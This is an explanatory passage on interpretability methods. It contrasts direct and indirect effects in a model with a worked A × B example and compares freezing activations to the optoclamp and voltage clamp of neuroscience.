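The separate effects do not always add up to the total. If the output is A × B and B always equals A, raising A from 1 to 2 raises the output from 1 to 4, a total effect of 3. With B held at 1, the same change in A raises the output to 2, so the direct effect is 1. Raising only B to 2 also raises the output to 2, so the effect through B is 1. These two effects sum to 2, and the remaining 1 appears only when A and B change together.

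Freezing is more precise than the optoclamp. It holds every chosen activation at its exact value for that prompt, with no delay, whereas the optoclamp holds only an average and lets individual neurons vary. Freezing also prevents self-repair by the frozen components. But combining a changed A with an unchanged B can put the network in a state it wouldn't normally reach and activate a pathway that is normally dormant.

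Freezing a component also provides a measurement. The program can calculate the value B would have taken after the change to A and subtract the frozen value. In the example, B would have been 2 and the researcher held it at 1, so the difference is 1. Like the current in voltage clamp, this difference measures what the intervention had to cancel. If it is near zero on every prompt, A hardly affects B, and freezing B cannot explain any difference in the output.
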